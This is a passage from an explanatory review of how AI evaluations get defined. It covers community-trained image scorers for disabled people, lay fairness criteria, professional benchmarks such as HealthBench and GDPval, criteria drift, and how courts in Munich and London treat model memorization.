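| Visual impairment, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Short stature, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If there were no ties, 0.22 would mean that the scorer and the lead order 61% of pairs the same way, and 0.50 would mean 75%. Random ordering would match the lead on about 50% of pairs. The scorer for visual impairment is therefore a weak guide to what its community wants, and the scorer for dwarfism in the United States is a decent one.

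Training clearly helped, since every scorer did significantly better than the untrained version of the same model. The comparison with LLaVAScore is less conclusive. LLaVAScore uses a general model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, and no disabled community had any part in it. The researchers made three comparisons, and each additional comparison raises the chance that one looks significant by luck. The usual Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017 for three comparisons, and none of the p-values is that low. For visual impairment, another existing metric, CAIRE, reached 0.17 and narrowed the gap further.

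The researchers blame the small samples, which is plausible because the differences all go the same way. But they claim in the paper's summary that the scorers align "significantly better" than widely used metrics, and their own tests don't show this for the strongest of those metrics. The evidence that three months of community work yields a better score than a free metric is encouraging but not yet conclusive.

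A tau of 1 is unrealistic, since people don't agree perfectly even with themselves. When one lead rated some of the pictures again six months later, the two rounds agreed at 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The scorer for visual impairment reached 0.24 on the same measure. The lead had mostly become stricter, noticing blindfolds and implausible guide dogs missed in the first round. The researchers interpret this as refined judgment. They may be right, but that would mean the scorer learned from the less refined ratings.

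### Filtering out bad pictures

The researchers also used the scorers as filters that let through only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of all pictures, including those that leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of those low-rated pictures and 69% to 90% of the good ones. This is a real improvement, although the untrained model was easy to beat because it accepted nearly everything.

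*Measuring Preferred Representation* presents this test as evidence of consequential validity, but the test doesn't examine how using the scores affects users or the community. It only compares the filter's choices with more ratings from the same lead. The filter discards between a tenth and nearly a third of the good pictures, so if a company applied it only to pictures of disabled people, people requesting those pictures could get fewer of them, or wait longer, than other users.

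The scorers also learned little or nothing about the worst pictures, because specialists removed them before the leads saw anything. The specialists took out pictures with malformed bodies, sexual or violent content, or demeaning additions such as pointed ears on a person with dwarfism. They also tried to remove pictures that left out the disability entirely. The researchers wanted to spare the leads an unpleasant task, and they say that nobody should use the scorers to detect extreme harm.

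The communities decided what the photographs should show, how to group and describe them, and how to rate each generated picture. They also control access to the published libraries. The researchers decided on the five-point scale, the generators, the screening, the test prompts, and the model and threshold for the filter.

The rubric's results are easier to challenge than a Community Scorer's. Another blind person can read the seven rules for a cane and say that the one about stripes is wrong. A Community Scorer would give her a score, such as a 2, without a reason. She could look through the library and the ratings, and the New York participants did show that people think well about concrete cases, but she couldn't point to the rule that produced the 2. This is a serious drawback for a company that has to defend a decision, though it may not matter much to one that only wants to sort pictures.

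### When people affected by a system write formulas

With a rubric or a library, software can only approximate what people meant. Software can apply a definition exactly if it can be written as a formula over a table of data, but turning a sense of fairness into a formula is difficult. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, worked on this with 18 people who had no training in AI. The scenario was a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, trained on a standard German dataset of 1,000 people with 20 features each, such as savings, job and age.

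Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing fairness metrics as examples, without limiting them to those eight. In sessions of about 95 minutes, each participant used a prototype tool to choose the features and groups to protect, pick or construct a metric, and set how much unfairness to tolerate. When the tool couldn't express an idea, a researcher programmed it during the session.

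The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used one of the eight metrics unchanged, though mostly on features that the law doesn't protect. One participant wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a good rating as other creditworthy people. Suppose 90% of creditworthy skilled applicants get a good rating, but only 75% of creditworthy unskilled applicants do. The gap is 15 percentage points, so the model fails if the participant tolerates at most 10. Most participants set their tolerance between 0% and 20%.

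Eight criteria combined existing metrics. For example, one participant required that changing an applicant's gender never change the rating, and also that men and women get good ratings equally often. A model that never sees gender meets the first requirement, but it will fail the second if it relies on savings and the women in the data have less saved.

Another 18 criteria concerned how the model decides rather than what it decides. Ten of these said that certain features should play no part in training. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant has a telephone. Such demands are understandable, but they are where lay definitions are most likely to disappoint the people who write them, because a model without gender can still reproduce a gap between men and women through the remaining features. Testing for that gap requires keeping the data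 on gender. One participant came close to this point, wanting such features out of the model but allowing that there might be statistical reasons to collect them.

The last six criteria were new outcome metrics. Luo and colleagues stress that 32 of the 47 criteria went beyond applying an existing metric, but fewer than 32 would surprise an expert. Three of the six "new" metrics use the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly rates as bad. Experts use this rate routinely, and it counts as new here because the researchers hadn't shown it to participants. Excluding features is also an old idea, known as "fairness through unawareness". It is still impressive that participants reached these ideas by themselves in an hour and a half.

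Participants had more say over the definition here than in either image project, since they set the features, groups, formulas, tolerances and order of priority. The researchers controlled the scenario, data, model and design of the tool. The 47 criteria came from 18 individuals, and the researchers didn't merge them into a shared standard. A bank couldn't use them as a single test without deciding whose criteria to use.

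### Depth of participation against repeatable scoring

Developers want scores they can reproduce later, on other models, without bringing people together again. But people's knowledge of their own lives tends to come out in long conversations about particular cases. All three projects try to hold those conversations once and reuse the results many times.

This works best when the definition doesn't depend on the model under test. A guide cane will look much the same next year, so its rubric can be reused for several generations of image generators. A Community Scorer is trained on pictures from three particular generators, so it may need new ratings once newer generators make different mistakes. Retraining is the easier part, since each scorer took less than three and a half hours to train on one graphics processor. Performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, and the scorer was unreliable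 for the one community that supplied fewer.

The number of communities is a bigger problem. Johnson and colleagues estimate that developers of general-purpose models would have to deal with thousands, and they accept that their own method can't scale to that many. The libraries can't either, since a thousand communities would need a thousand contracts, 400,000 photographs and 300,000 ratings. Even then, the rubrics cover single objects, not whole scenes, and a guide-cane rubric from Britain may be wrong for Tanzania.

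Johnson and colleagues propose to save effort by having a language model draft the rubric and asking a few community members whether it looks right. The developer holds full workshops only if it doesn't. With GPT-4o's drafts, this check would probably have shown that the braille notetaker needed workshops and the saree didn't. But people who see a finished definition tend to approve of it, as the researchers in New York noticed. Reviewers would readily catch a draft that wrongly requires a screen, but they could easily approve one that omits which keyboard blind people would rather show the world, because nothing in the draft is wrong.

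They also suggest collecting answers in writing, over several rounds, or starting from themes found in earlier studies. Their own workshops give some reason to think live discussion is worth the effort, because it was in discussion that participants explained why a feature mattered, and those explanations became the rubrics' headings.

A developer can also let communities shape the test data. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), on healthcare chatbots, as one example. It also cites *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) in support of community participation in evaluations that allow more than one view.

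The most extreme position is to have a separate definition for each person. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, propose something like this for devices that speak on behalf of disabled people. The user reports what she meant, the person she was talking to reports what came across, and evaluators judge the gap by criteria she sets. The method is untested, and it makes results much harder to compare. But if one user wants to deliver her jokes on time and another wants to sound like someone from her home town, neither could use a single ranking of devices to decide which one to buy.

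## What changes when practising professionals help define an evaluation?

A speech device is so personal that each user might reasonably define a good one differently. Lawyers, doctors and reporters, by contrast, share standards for their work, which they learn in training and apply to one another every day. A developer testing whether an AI system writes good legal memos might therefore expect lawyers to have a definition ready. But developers have asked professionals to do very different things, and the claim that experts helped build a benchmark tends to hide those differences.

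A professional can supply test items for an evaluation, grade outputs, or decide what competence means. Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI system that writes handover notes for the next shift. A nurse could contribute a realistic patient chart as a test item, or grade the notes the system produces from it. She could also decide what competence means, for example by saying that an accurate note is still a bad one if it takes five minutes to read, so the test penalizes length. Even with excellent charts and careful grading by nurses, the test could still measure the wrong thing.

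### Lawyers' categories and doctors' checklists

Lawyers helped decide what counts as competence in LegalBench (Guha et al., 2023), a benchmark of legal reasoning. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar et al., 2025) reports that language-technology researchers and legal professionals created its tasks together. Lawyers distinguish between spotting a legal issue, recalling the relevant rule and applying it to the facts, and LegalBench sorts its tasks along similar lines. A model that can recite a statute but fails to identify when it applies will do well in one category and badly in another, and a single score for "legal reasoning" would hide that difference.

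Later benchmarks with professional input have moved towards grading answers against specific checklists and towards testing whole pieces of work. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses checklists. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries contributed. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation. HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, reports that the physicians covered 26 specialties and that each conversation has its own physician-written rubric. According to TechRound, a technology news site, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applies the criteria to produce a score between 0 and 1.

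The physicians' main job was therefore to decide what competence means in each conversation. For example, a doctor who writes that a reply about chest pain must urge the user to call an ambulance has decided what a good answer is in that case. A model grades the replies. Some of the conversations were synthetic, and others came from people who tried to expose weaknesses.

OpenAI's design limits what the doctors' criteria can cover. The system answers only the user's last message, so a doctor can reward a reply for asking about other medicines but can't make the score depend on whether the patient understood the reply or came to harm afterwards. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty, so the score doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a good answer. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists emergency referrals and context-seeking among the criteria's seven themes,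 and a company choosing a chatbot for a pharmacy might care about one theme far more than the rest.

Adding up points also involves a medical judgment. Suppose a checklist gives 10 points for urging emergency care and 5 points for each of four other things. A reply that does only those four earns 20 of the 30 points, though many doctors would call it a failure. The community rubrics for canes and drums had the opposite weakness, because a picture failed if it missed any one criterion.

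### Real work, and OpenAI's choice of which work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes another OpenAI benchmark, in which professionals supplied the tasks and did the grading. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited at least five professionals for each occupation and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Recruits needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

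For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models, and said which they preferred and why. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time.

The graders also helped decide what counted as competence, because they could consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. But each grader applied their own standard. Patwardhan and colleagues later categorized the graders' written reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while three rival models lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. These reasons reveal some of the graders' standards, though nobody had agreed on them beforehand.

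OpenAI still made the larger choices. It chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o classified each task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. This rule excludes work that people do mostly away from a screen, however many people depend on it.

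OpenAI also left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and it put the full context of each task in the prompt. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, and it struggled most with working out the context. An accountant might say that working out what the client needs is a large part of the job. A high score on GDPval currently means competence at work that somebody else has already defined. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan more interactive tasks.

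The choice of win rate as the main metric also matters, because it counts all losses equally. When professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing work again, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated roughly 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a label that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A hospital might well prefer a model that loses more often but never makes a catastrophic mistake.

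The estimates of time saved depend just as heavily on definitions. A task takes a professional 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 about four and a half, so the model is 90 times faster if only the time spent producing the work counts. Checking that work takes another 109 minutes. If the professional then redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 doesn't win, the average rises to about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), and using the model is only 1.12 times faster. Neither figure includes the consequences of a catastrophic mistake that the checker misses.

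### What journalists wanted to measure

Li and colleagues began by asking what competence means. They invited 23 people with experience of AI in news to a one-day workshop at a US university. Only three had "reporter" in their job title. Five worked in universities, and many of the others were engineers, strategists or managers, so the group's views may differ from those of reporters working to deadline.

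Before the workshop, Li and colleagues ran a survey on how important it was to test AI on various tasks and values. From the answers and earlier research, they picked six tasks, including summarization and fact-checking, and six values, including accuracy, transparency and timeliness. Each participant joined two 90-minute sessions in a group of three or four. When the topic was a task, participants discussed how they used AI for it and how they would assess the AI. When the topic was a value, which the researchers deliberately left undefined, they discussed how an AI system could violate it and how they would test for that. The researchers took notes instead of recording, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules.

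Participants mostly wanted to know how well a model did their exact task, which they could rarely learn from existing benchmarks. They judged models by trying them out and trusting their instincts, which some called "vibe-based" evaluation. The criteria they described depended on who would use the output and on the kind of story. For summaries that go straight to readers, they cared about length and whether the summary holds people's attention. For summaries that reporters use during research, they cared more about bias and whether claims are attributed to sources. They wanted tension in stories that rely on narrative and accuracy in factual ones.

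They also proposed measuring how long an editor needs to make an output publishable, whether a model signals uncertainty, and whether search results are both relevant and varied. Someone suggested testing prompts from novices as well as experts. A benchmark with one carefully written prompt per task can't show whether a colleague who writes clumsy prompts will get useful results.

Participants disagreed about what kind of evaluation they wanted. Some wanted a common benchmark to put pressure on AI companies and help newsrooms decide whether to switch to a new model. Many others wanted a "cookbook", a set of instructions for testing models on their own work. They also disagreed about what data to use. A newsroom's internal documents resemble its real work, and AI companies are less likely to have trained on them, but nobody outside the newsroom can check the resulting scores. In several sessions,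 participants asked who counts as an expert, since editors, lawyers and the audience might each set a different standard.

Some of the objections can't be turned into a metric. Participants said that nobody can hold an AI system accountable, partly because its results are hard to reproduce. Measuring reproducibility wouldn't resolve this objection, because a model that gives the same answer every time still can't take responsibility for a false accusation in print. An objection like this is better understood as a reason to keep a person in charge of the task.

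Li and colleagues then built a prototype cookbook of three notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code readers can edit and run. Each tests how well models extract information from data that journalists had used for a published story, such as an investigation into banned goods on Amazon. All three measure accuracy against the reporters' labels. One also measures uncertainty, by checking how models handle cases that a reporter had marked "unsure".

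That is much less than participants had asked for, mainly because little suitable data was available. Some organisations were willing to share internal material for research, but none would let the researchers publish it. Few public datasets included reporters' judgments, and those that did came from finished stories. So although participants helped define what a good evaluation would measure, the prototype's measures depended largely on the available labels. A newsroom can still replace the data, prompts and metrics with its own, which is the main attraction of a cookbook.

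### Teaching experts and a judge they couldn't test

Professionals can also write criteria that a model judge will apply. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at a private US university that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks and observed about 71 hours of its work. The experts were staff of the university's teaching centre and others with a background in pedagogy.

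The experts first supplied example dialogues. The team had hoped to record real consultations, but worried that this would damage trust between consultants and instructors. Instead, eighteen experts typed advice to a simulated instructor, which produced more than 130 dialogues. These were too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them, but did not directly check the quality of the synthetic ones.

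The developers then drafted evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice. They found the draft generic and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve it. The experts edited the criteria, compared the judge's scores with their own view of the chatbot's replies, and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

Experts took part for several reasons, including pay and curiosity about AI. One wanted to recommend the tool to colleagues from first-hand experience, and another thought it useful for a sceptic to take part. They trusted the project because their own university ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Even so, one expert spoke of handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take their job.

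The experts found the workshops confusing. Their task was to judge the criteria a model used to judge the chatbot, but they kept saying what they wanted from the chatbot itself. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". Another would have liked to see the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with experience at work.

A more serious problem was that nobody could change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed. When experts noticed that the judge disagreed with them, they tried to fix the wording but had to guess at the effect. They made the criteria more descriptive and adjusted some scales, but didn't restructure anything. The format gave them little chance to find out what was wrong with the developers' draft, so the small number of changes doesn't show that the draft was nearly right.

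The experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify each rating, so the developers soon took over the grading, believing they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the automated judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, although changing the prompt could still shift its scores.

The developers also decided which criteria counted. If nearly every output got a perfect score on a criterion, the technical lead thought that "maybe that criterion is not important", and the team tried another that separated the models better. That is sensible for choosing between two models, but it can remove the criteria that matter most. If both chatbots always respect an instructor's confidentiality, a confidentiality criterion won't distinguish them, but the team still needs to know if an update makes one of them stop.

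When some criteria repeatedly revealed weaknesses in the chatbot, the developers changed its training and prompts. Szymanski and colleagues don't name these criteria, so readers can't tell whether the experts' edits led to the changes or the developers' original draft would have led to them anyway. One developer guessed that expert input would raise the quality of the criteria from about six out of ten to nine, but the team didn't measure this.

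### People change their criteria as they grade

Even experts with a responsive judge might not have settled on their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine industry practitioners a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. The model had to extract the names of things mentioned in tweets. The tool suggested criteria, had the user mark outputs as good or bad, and selected the checks that best matched those marks.

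The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also learned what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output in which an extracted name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to pass outputs in which *most* of the names were proper nouns.

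The threshold for passing matters a lot for scores. Suppose a model extracts five names from every tweet, and four of them are proper nouns each time. The same outputs score 0% if all five must be proper nouns and 100% if most must be.

The two kinds of drift deserve different treatment. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen failure usually improves the definition, as it did when the arthritis patients brought up fatigue. Relaxing a criterion because the model keeps failing it is more suspect, since the model's performance is then shaping the standard meant to measure it. But relaxing it can be justified if the original rule was unreasonably strict. A reviewer could ask herself whether she would make the same allowance for a junior colleague.

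Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would eliminate drift. They compare drift to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common errors, and to courts, where new cases keep testing the meaning of a rule. They didn't test this with longer sessions, and their participants were software practitioners grading somebody else's task. A lawyer with 20 years of experience might have firmer criteria for judging a contract.

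A follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), suggests that professionals are affected too. Domain experts and lay users wrote criteria both before and while reviewing outputs, and some themes became less common during the review. The outputs may have narrowed people's attention. Someone who has just read three badly formatted answers is likely to write a criterion about formatting and may forget one about safety. Language models that wrote criteria showed a similar tendency. The paper therefore raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the outputs people happened to see.

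*ValiAssist* (2026) is a tool for checking AI-written feedback on students' programming. Instructors had hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the case in front of them. The tool shows which passages triggered each part of a criterion, and instructors can add examples and counterexamples until the criterion picks out the right passages.

Because of criteria drift, an evaluator can't realistically fix a definition before anyone has seen an output, but she can fix it before computing the scores she will publish. She can let professionals revise the criteria on a first batch of outputs, preferably from several models so that the criteria aren't tailored to one model's outputs. Then she freezes the criteria and scores a new batch. If a later model fails in a new way, she can revise the criteria again, as long as she also rescores the old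 outputs.

### From a worry at work to something measurable

All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen the evaluation target. In a workplace, people usually begin with worries. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a procedure for turning these worries into targets before anyone selects a test. It goes roughly like this:

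1. Collect the basic facts: who is involved, what the system is for, what constraints people work under, and which rules apply.
2. Ask people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops or surveys, and read the relevant documents.
3. Group and filter the answers, and turn them into named, defined things to measure.
4. Describe how the system's behaviour could lead to each outcome, and what an observer would see if it did.
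5. Write this up in a "Context Brief", along with what remains uncertain and what evidence would settle it.

Evaluators then use the brief to choose their methods. They can answer some questions from the model's outputs alone, while others require watching people use the system. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to summarize documents, suggest topics, or serve as a limited substitute for people who are hard to reach. But they warn that evaluators usually learn about incentives, time pressure and unofficial workarounds only by talking to people directly.

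The example is a hypothetical railway company with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to screen applicants for a safety-critical job. The system ranks the applicants, and human-resources staff can question a chatbot about them. One worry, which the brief calls "over-reliance", is that employees will rely on the tool too much and lose important skills. According to the brief, this could happen when staff with many applications and little time get used to trusting whoever is ranked at the top. The evidence needed includes how often and in which direction staff override the ranking, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

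The brief shows that testing the model alone can't answer the question, but it doesn't specify a measure. If staff override 2% of rankings, they may be trusting the tool blindly, or the tool may be right 98% of the time. An evaluator could tell these apart by having staff assess some applications before they see the ranking, or by inserting a few rankings with known mistakes and counting how many the staff correct. The evaluator would also have to specify what rate of missed mistakes counts as over-reliance.

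Some of the example's other targets are less precise than the worries behind them. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" becomes "productivity", and a question about who benefits and who takes on new risks becomes "fairness and equity". The manager's question about rework is close to something an evaluator could measure in hours per week, while "productivity" could mean many things. Teams that use the procedure would benefit from keeping the original question next to the label.

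Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real workplaces to future work, so there is no evidence yet that a Context Brief leads to better evaluations or decisions. They expect difficulties because many organisations have incomplete records or lack the skills to run such a process. In their example, the interviews are with human-resources staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Applicants are listed among the people affected but are not interviewed, so the company is unlikely to learn that a rejected applicant wants to know why the system ranked her low.

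## How do courts, regulators and standards bodies shape what is measured?

The railway company could decide for itself what "over-reliance" means, but judges decide what the words in a law mean, and a company that loses in court has to comply even if its engineers find the meaning odd. Judges have begun to decide what "memorization" means, a word that machine-learning researchers had already defined for their own purposes.

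*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) begins with a lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles. When prompted with the beginning of an article, GPT-4 would continue with hundreds of words that differed from the original in only a few places. OpenAI called this misuse and said its models don't typically behave that way.

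The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the newspaper might as well sue a toothpick company, because anyone who measures a toothpick to exactly the right point, converts the length into binary and translates it into English can read that day's lead article. But finding that point requires already having the whole article, so the toothpick contributes nothing. When someone gives GPT-4 two paragraphs and gets back the next five, however, the model has supplied text that wasn't in the prompt.

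### How researchers count memorized text

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They call it extraction when a user sets out to get such a copy by prompting and succeeds, and regurgitation when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. A model that regurgitates text has memorized it, but a model can also memorize text that nobody has managed to get out.

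They compare this to Google Books. Google stores every page of the books it has scanned but shows searchers snippets an eighth of a page long. It permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten. If the collection were a model, it would have memorized the withheld pages but would never regurgitate them.

Researchers can't read memorized text directly in a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. They usually measure memorization by trying to extract text, so the result depends on how hard they try. Longer prompts from the original tend to extract more, and so do repeated attempts. With the most popular method, researchers prompt the model once and record whether it reproduces the text, although real users can ask repeatedly and get different answers. If a model reproduces a certain song in 1% of its answers, a single attempt will probably miss it, but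 someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Researchers also have to choose how long a match must be to count. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main studies. A 2021 study triggered word-for-word continuations that often exceeded 50 to 100 tokens, or roughly 40 to 75 words, and a 2023 study recovered passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens from commercial models.

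Images have no tokens, so Nicholas Carlini, who worked on several of these studies, counted two images as the same only if their pixels were nearly identical. He accepted that this would miss many memorized images because he was studying privacy and wanted a minimum that nobody could dispute. Such a figure is probably too low if read as an estimate of how much the model has memorized.

Wallach and colleagues ask what an evaluator should do when the training data is unavailable, as is normal with commercial models. Researchers then rely on proxies, and may not know whether an article they recovered was one training example or several.

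### What copyright law asks instead

Haviv and colleagues, computer scientists and law professors in Israel who write mainly about US law, list three conditions for copyright infringement. First, the copied material must be original expression that the law protects, which excludes facts and ideas. Second, it must have been copied, and liability depends on access to the original and substantial similarity to its protected parts. Third, no exception can apply, such as fair use, which permits some uses case by case.

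The length of a copied phrase is a poor guide to whether copying it infringes copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a US court that found the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright. Another court held that "most personal sort of deodorant" wasn't copyrightable. The second phrase is longer, so no minimum length is consistent with both rulings.

Closeness is also a poor guide, because the law protects some works more broadly than others. A news article that mainly conveys facts gets "thin" protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. A novel with distinctive characters gets "thick" protection, so a thorough paraphrase can still infringe. The technical and legal questions therefore come apart in both directions:

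| Output | Evidence of memorization? | Could it infringe? |
|---|---|---|
| An alphabetical list of the fifty US states | Yes | No, because the list isn't copyrightable |
| The text of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* | Yes | No, because the book is in the public domain |
| A new picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford | No | Possibly, because the law can protect the character |
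| A newspaper article, almost word for word | Yes | Possibly, unless an exception applies |

An evaluator who searches a model's outputs for long matches with its training data would catch the first two outputs but miss the picture. Haviv and colleagues conclude that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that copying doesn't always infringe, and add that whether it does can depend on facts no test of the model would reveal. For example, the same output might be fair use from a free, non-profit service but infringement from a paid one.

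Privacy requires another definition of what to count. A chatbot that gives out someone's phone number may harm that person, so a privacy test should count the number, though a copyright test should ignore it because nobody has a copyright in a phone number.

### Is the model itself a copy?

The two papers disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. The US Copyright Act defines copies as objects from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann read this as defining a copy by its function. A disc of the film *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film. A computer drive containing the film is also a copy, even at a lower resolution and in a different file format. By the same reasoning, a model is a copy of any work that someone can extract from it, regardless of how its weights represent the work. Cooper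 and Grimmelmann take no position on whether such copies infringe copyright.

Haviv and colleagues reply that containing a work's information isn't enough to make something a copy of it. If nobody has the key to an encrypted PDF, the file arguably isn't a copy of the document, although it holds as much information as the readable version. They add that extraction methods, unlike a PDF reader, are unreliable and use what the researcher already knows. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the book. They also compare these methods with studies that reconstruct pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them. Those studies show that the brain signals contain information about the picture, but not that the brain contains a copy of it.

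The comparison with brains is weaker than it looks, because the programs that reconstruct the pictures have learned from many other images and fill in what the signal lacks. Part of the result therefore comes from outside the brain. A chatbot that can't search the web gets only the prompt from outside, so if it answers a song title with the full lyrics, the words came from the model.

The point about encryption is better, because a model may reproduce some passages only for a person who already owns the book, pastes in long stretches of it and tries hundreds of times. If so, it is unclear whether the model "contains" those passages in any sense that should matter to a court. Haviv and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers report what prior knowledge they used. Readers could then compare how much of the book the researchers supplied with how much the model produced.

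Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role. In a US case about a cable company's recording service, the court held that subscribers made the copies, because they chose which programmes to record. Cooper and Grimmelmann respond to a similar comparison with video recorders by noting that a recorder doesn't come with films already on it.

### Nine songs in Munich

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, a society that manages musicians' copyrights, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). GEMA had typed simple requests into ChatGPT, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and received the lyrics, sometimes exact and sometimes slightly changed.

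According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics but disagreed about the legal significance of this. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and don't store particular texts, and that users' prompts are responsible for the output.

The court ruled that the models contained the lyrics because people could get them out again. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court considered it irrelevant that the models hold the lyrics as probability values. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model a song was. ChatGPT's errors, mostly at the beginning or end of a text, didn't matter as long as the song was recognizable. The court also thought the outputs were too long and complex to match the lyrics by coincidence.

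The court drew on computer-science research to reach this view. Haviv and colleagues worry about courts relying on such research, because researchers designed their extraction methods for privacy and security. That worry applies less here than in a case built on an elaborate attack, because GEMA's evidence came from questions any fan might ask.

The definition also determined whether OpenAI could use an exception in EU law that permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to assemble a training set, but held that it doesn't cover copies inside the trained model. If the court had regarded the weights as mere patterns, there would have been no copies in them, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed the exception for the model.

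The court held OpenAI liable because it controlled the process that produced the outputs, but allowed that a user who "provoked" an output might be responsible instead. Simple prompts didn't count as provocation. The difference between regurgitation and deliberate extraction therefore has some legal weight in Germany. If a tester pastes in half a song to get the other half, the result may be weaker evidence of OpenAI's liability than if the tester asks for the chorus.

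The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, to disclose how it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages. Each violation could cost up to €250,000. OpenAI has appealed, and the case is before Munich's Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the court misunderstood how models work.

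### A model in London that stores nothing

One week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had sued over the use of its photographs in training and over the pictures Stable Diffusion produced. It dropped both claims after accepting that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether training on someone's photographs infringes copyright in Britain.

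The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies that somebody else may have made. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to prove that somebody had imported Stable Diffusion into the UK, or had possessed it or offered it there. Getty also had to prove that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew this or had reason to believe it.

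Getty failed because the judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy". She described them as the product of patterns and features learned during training. OpenAI made a similar argument unsuccessfully in Munich.

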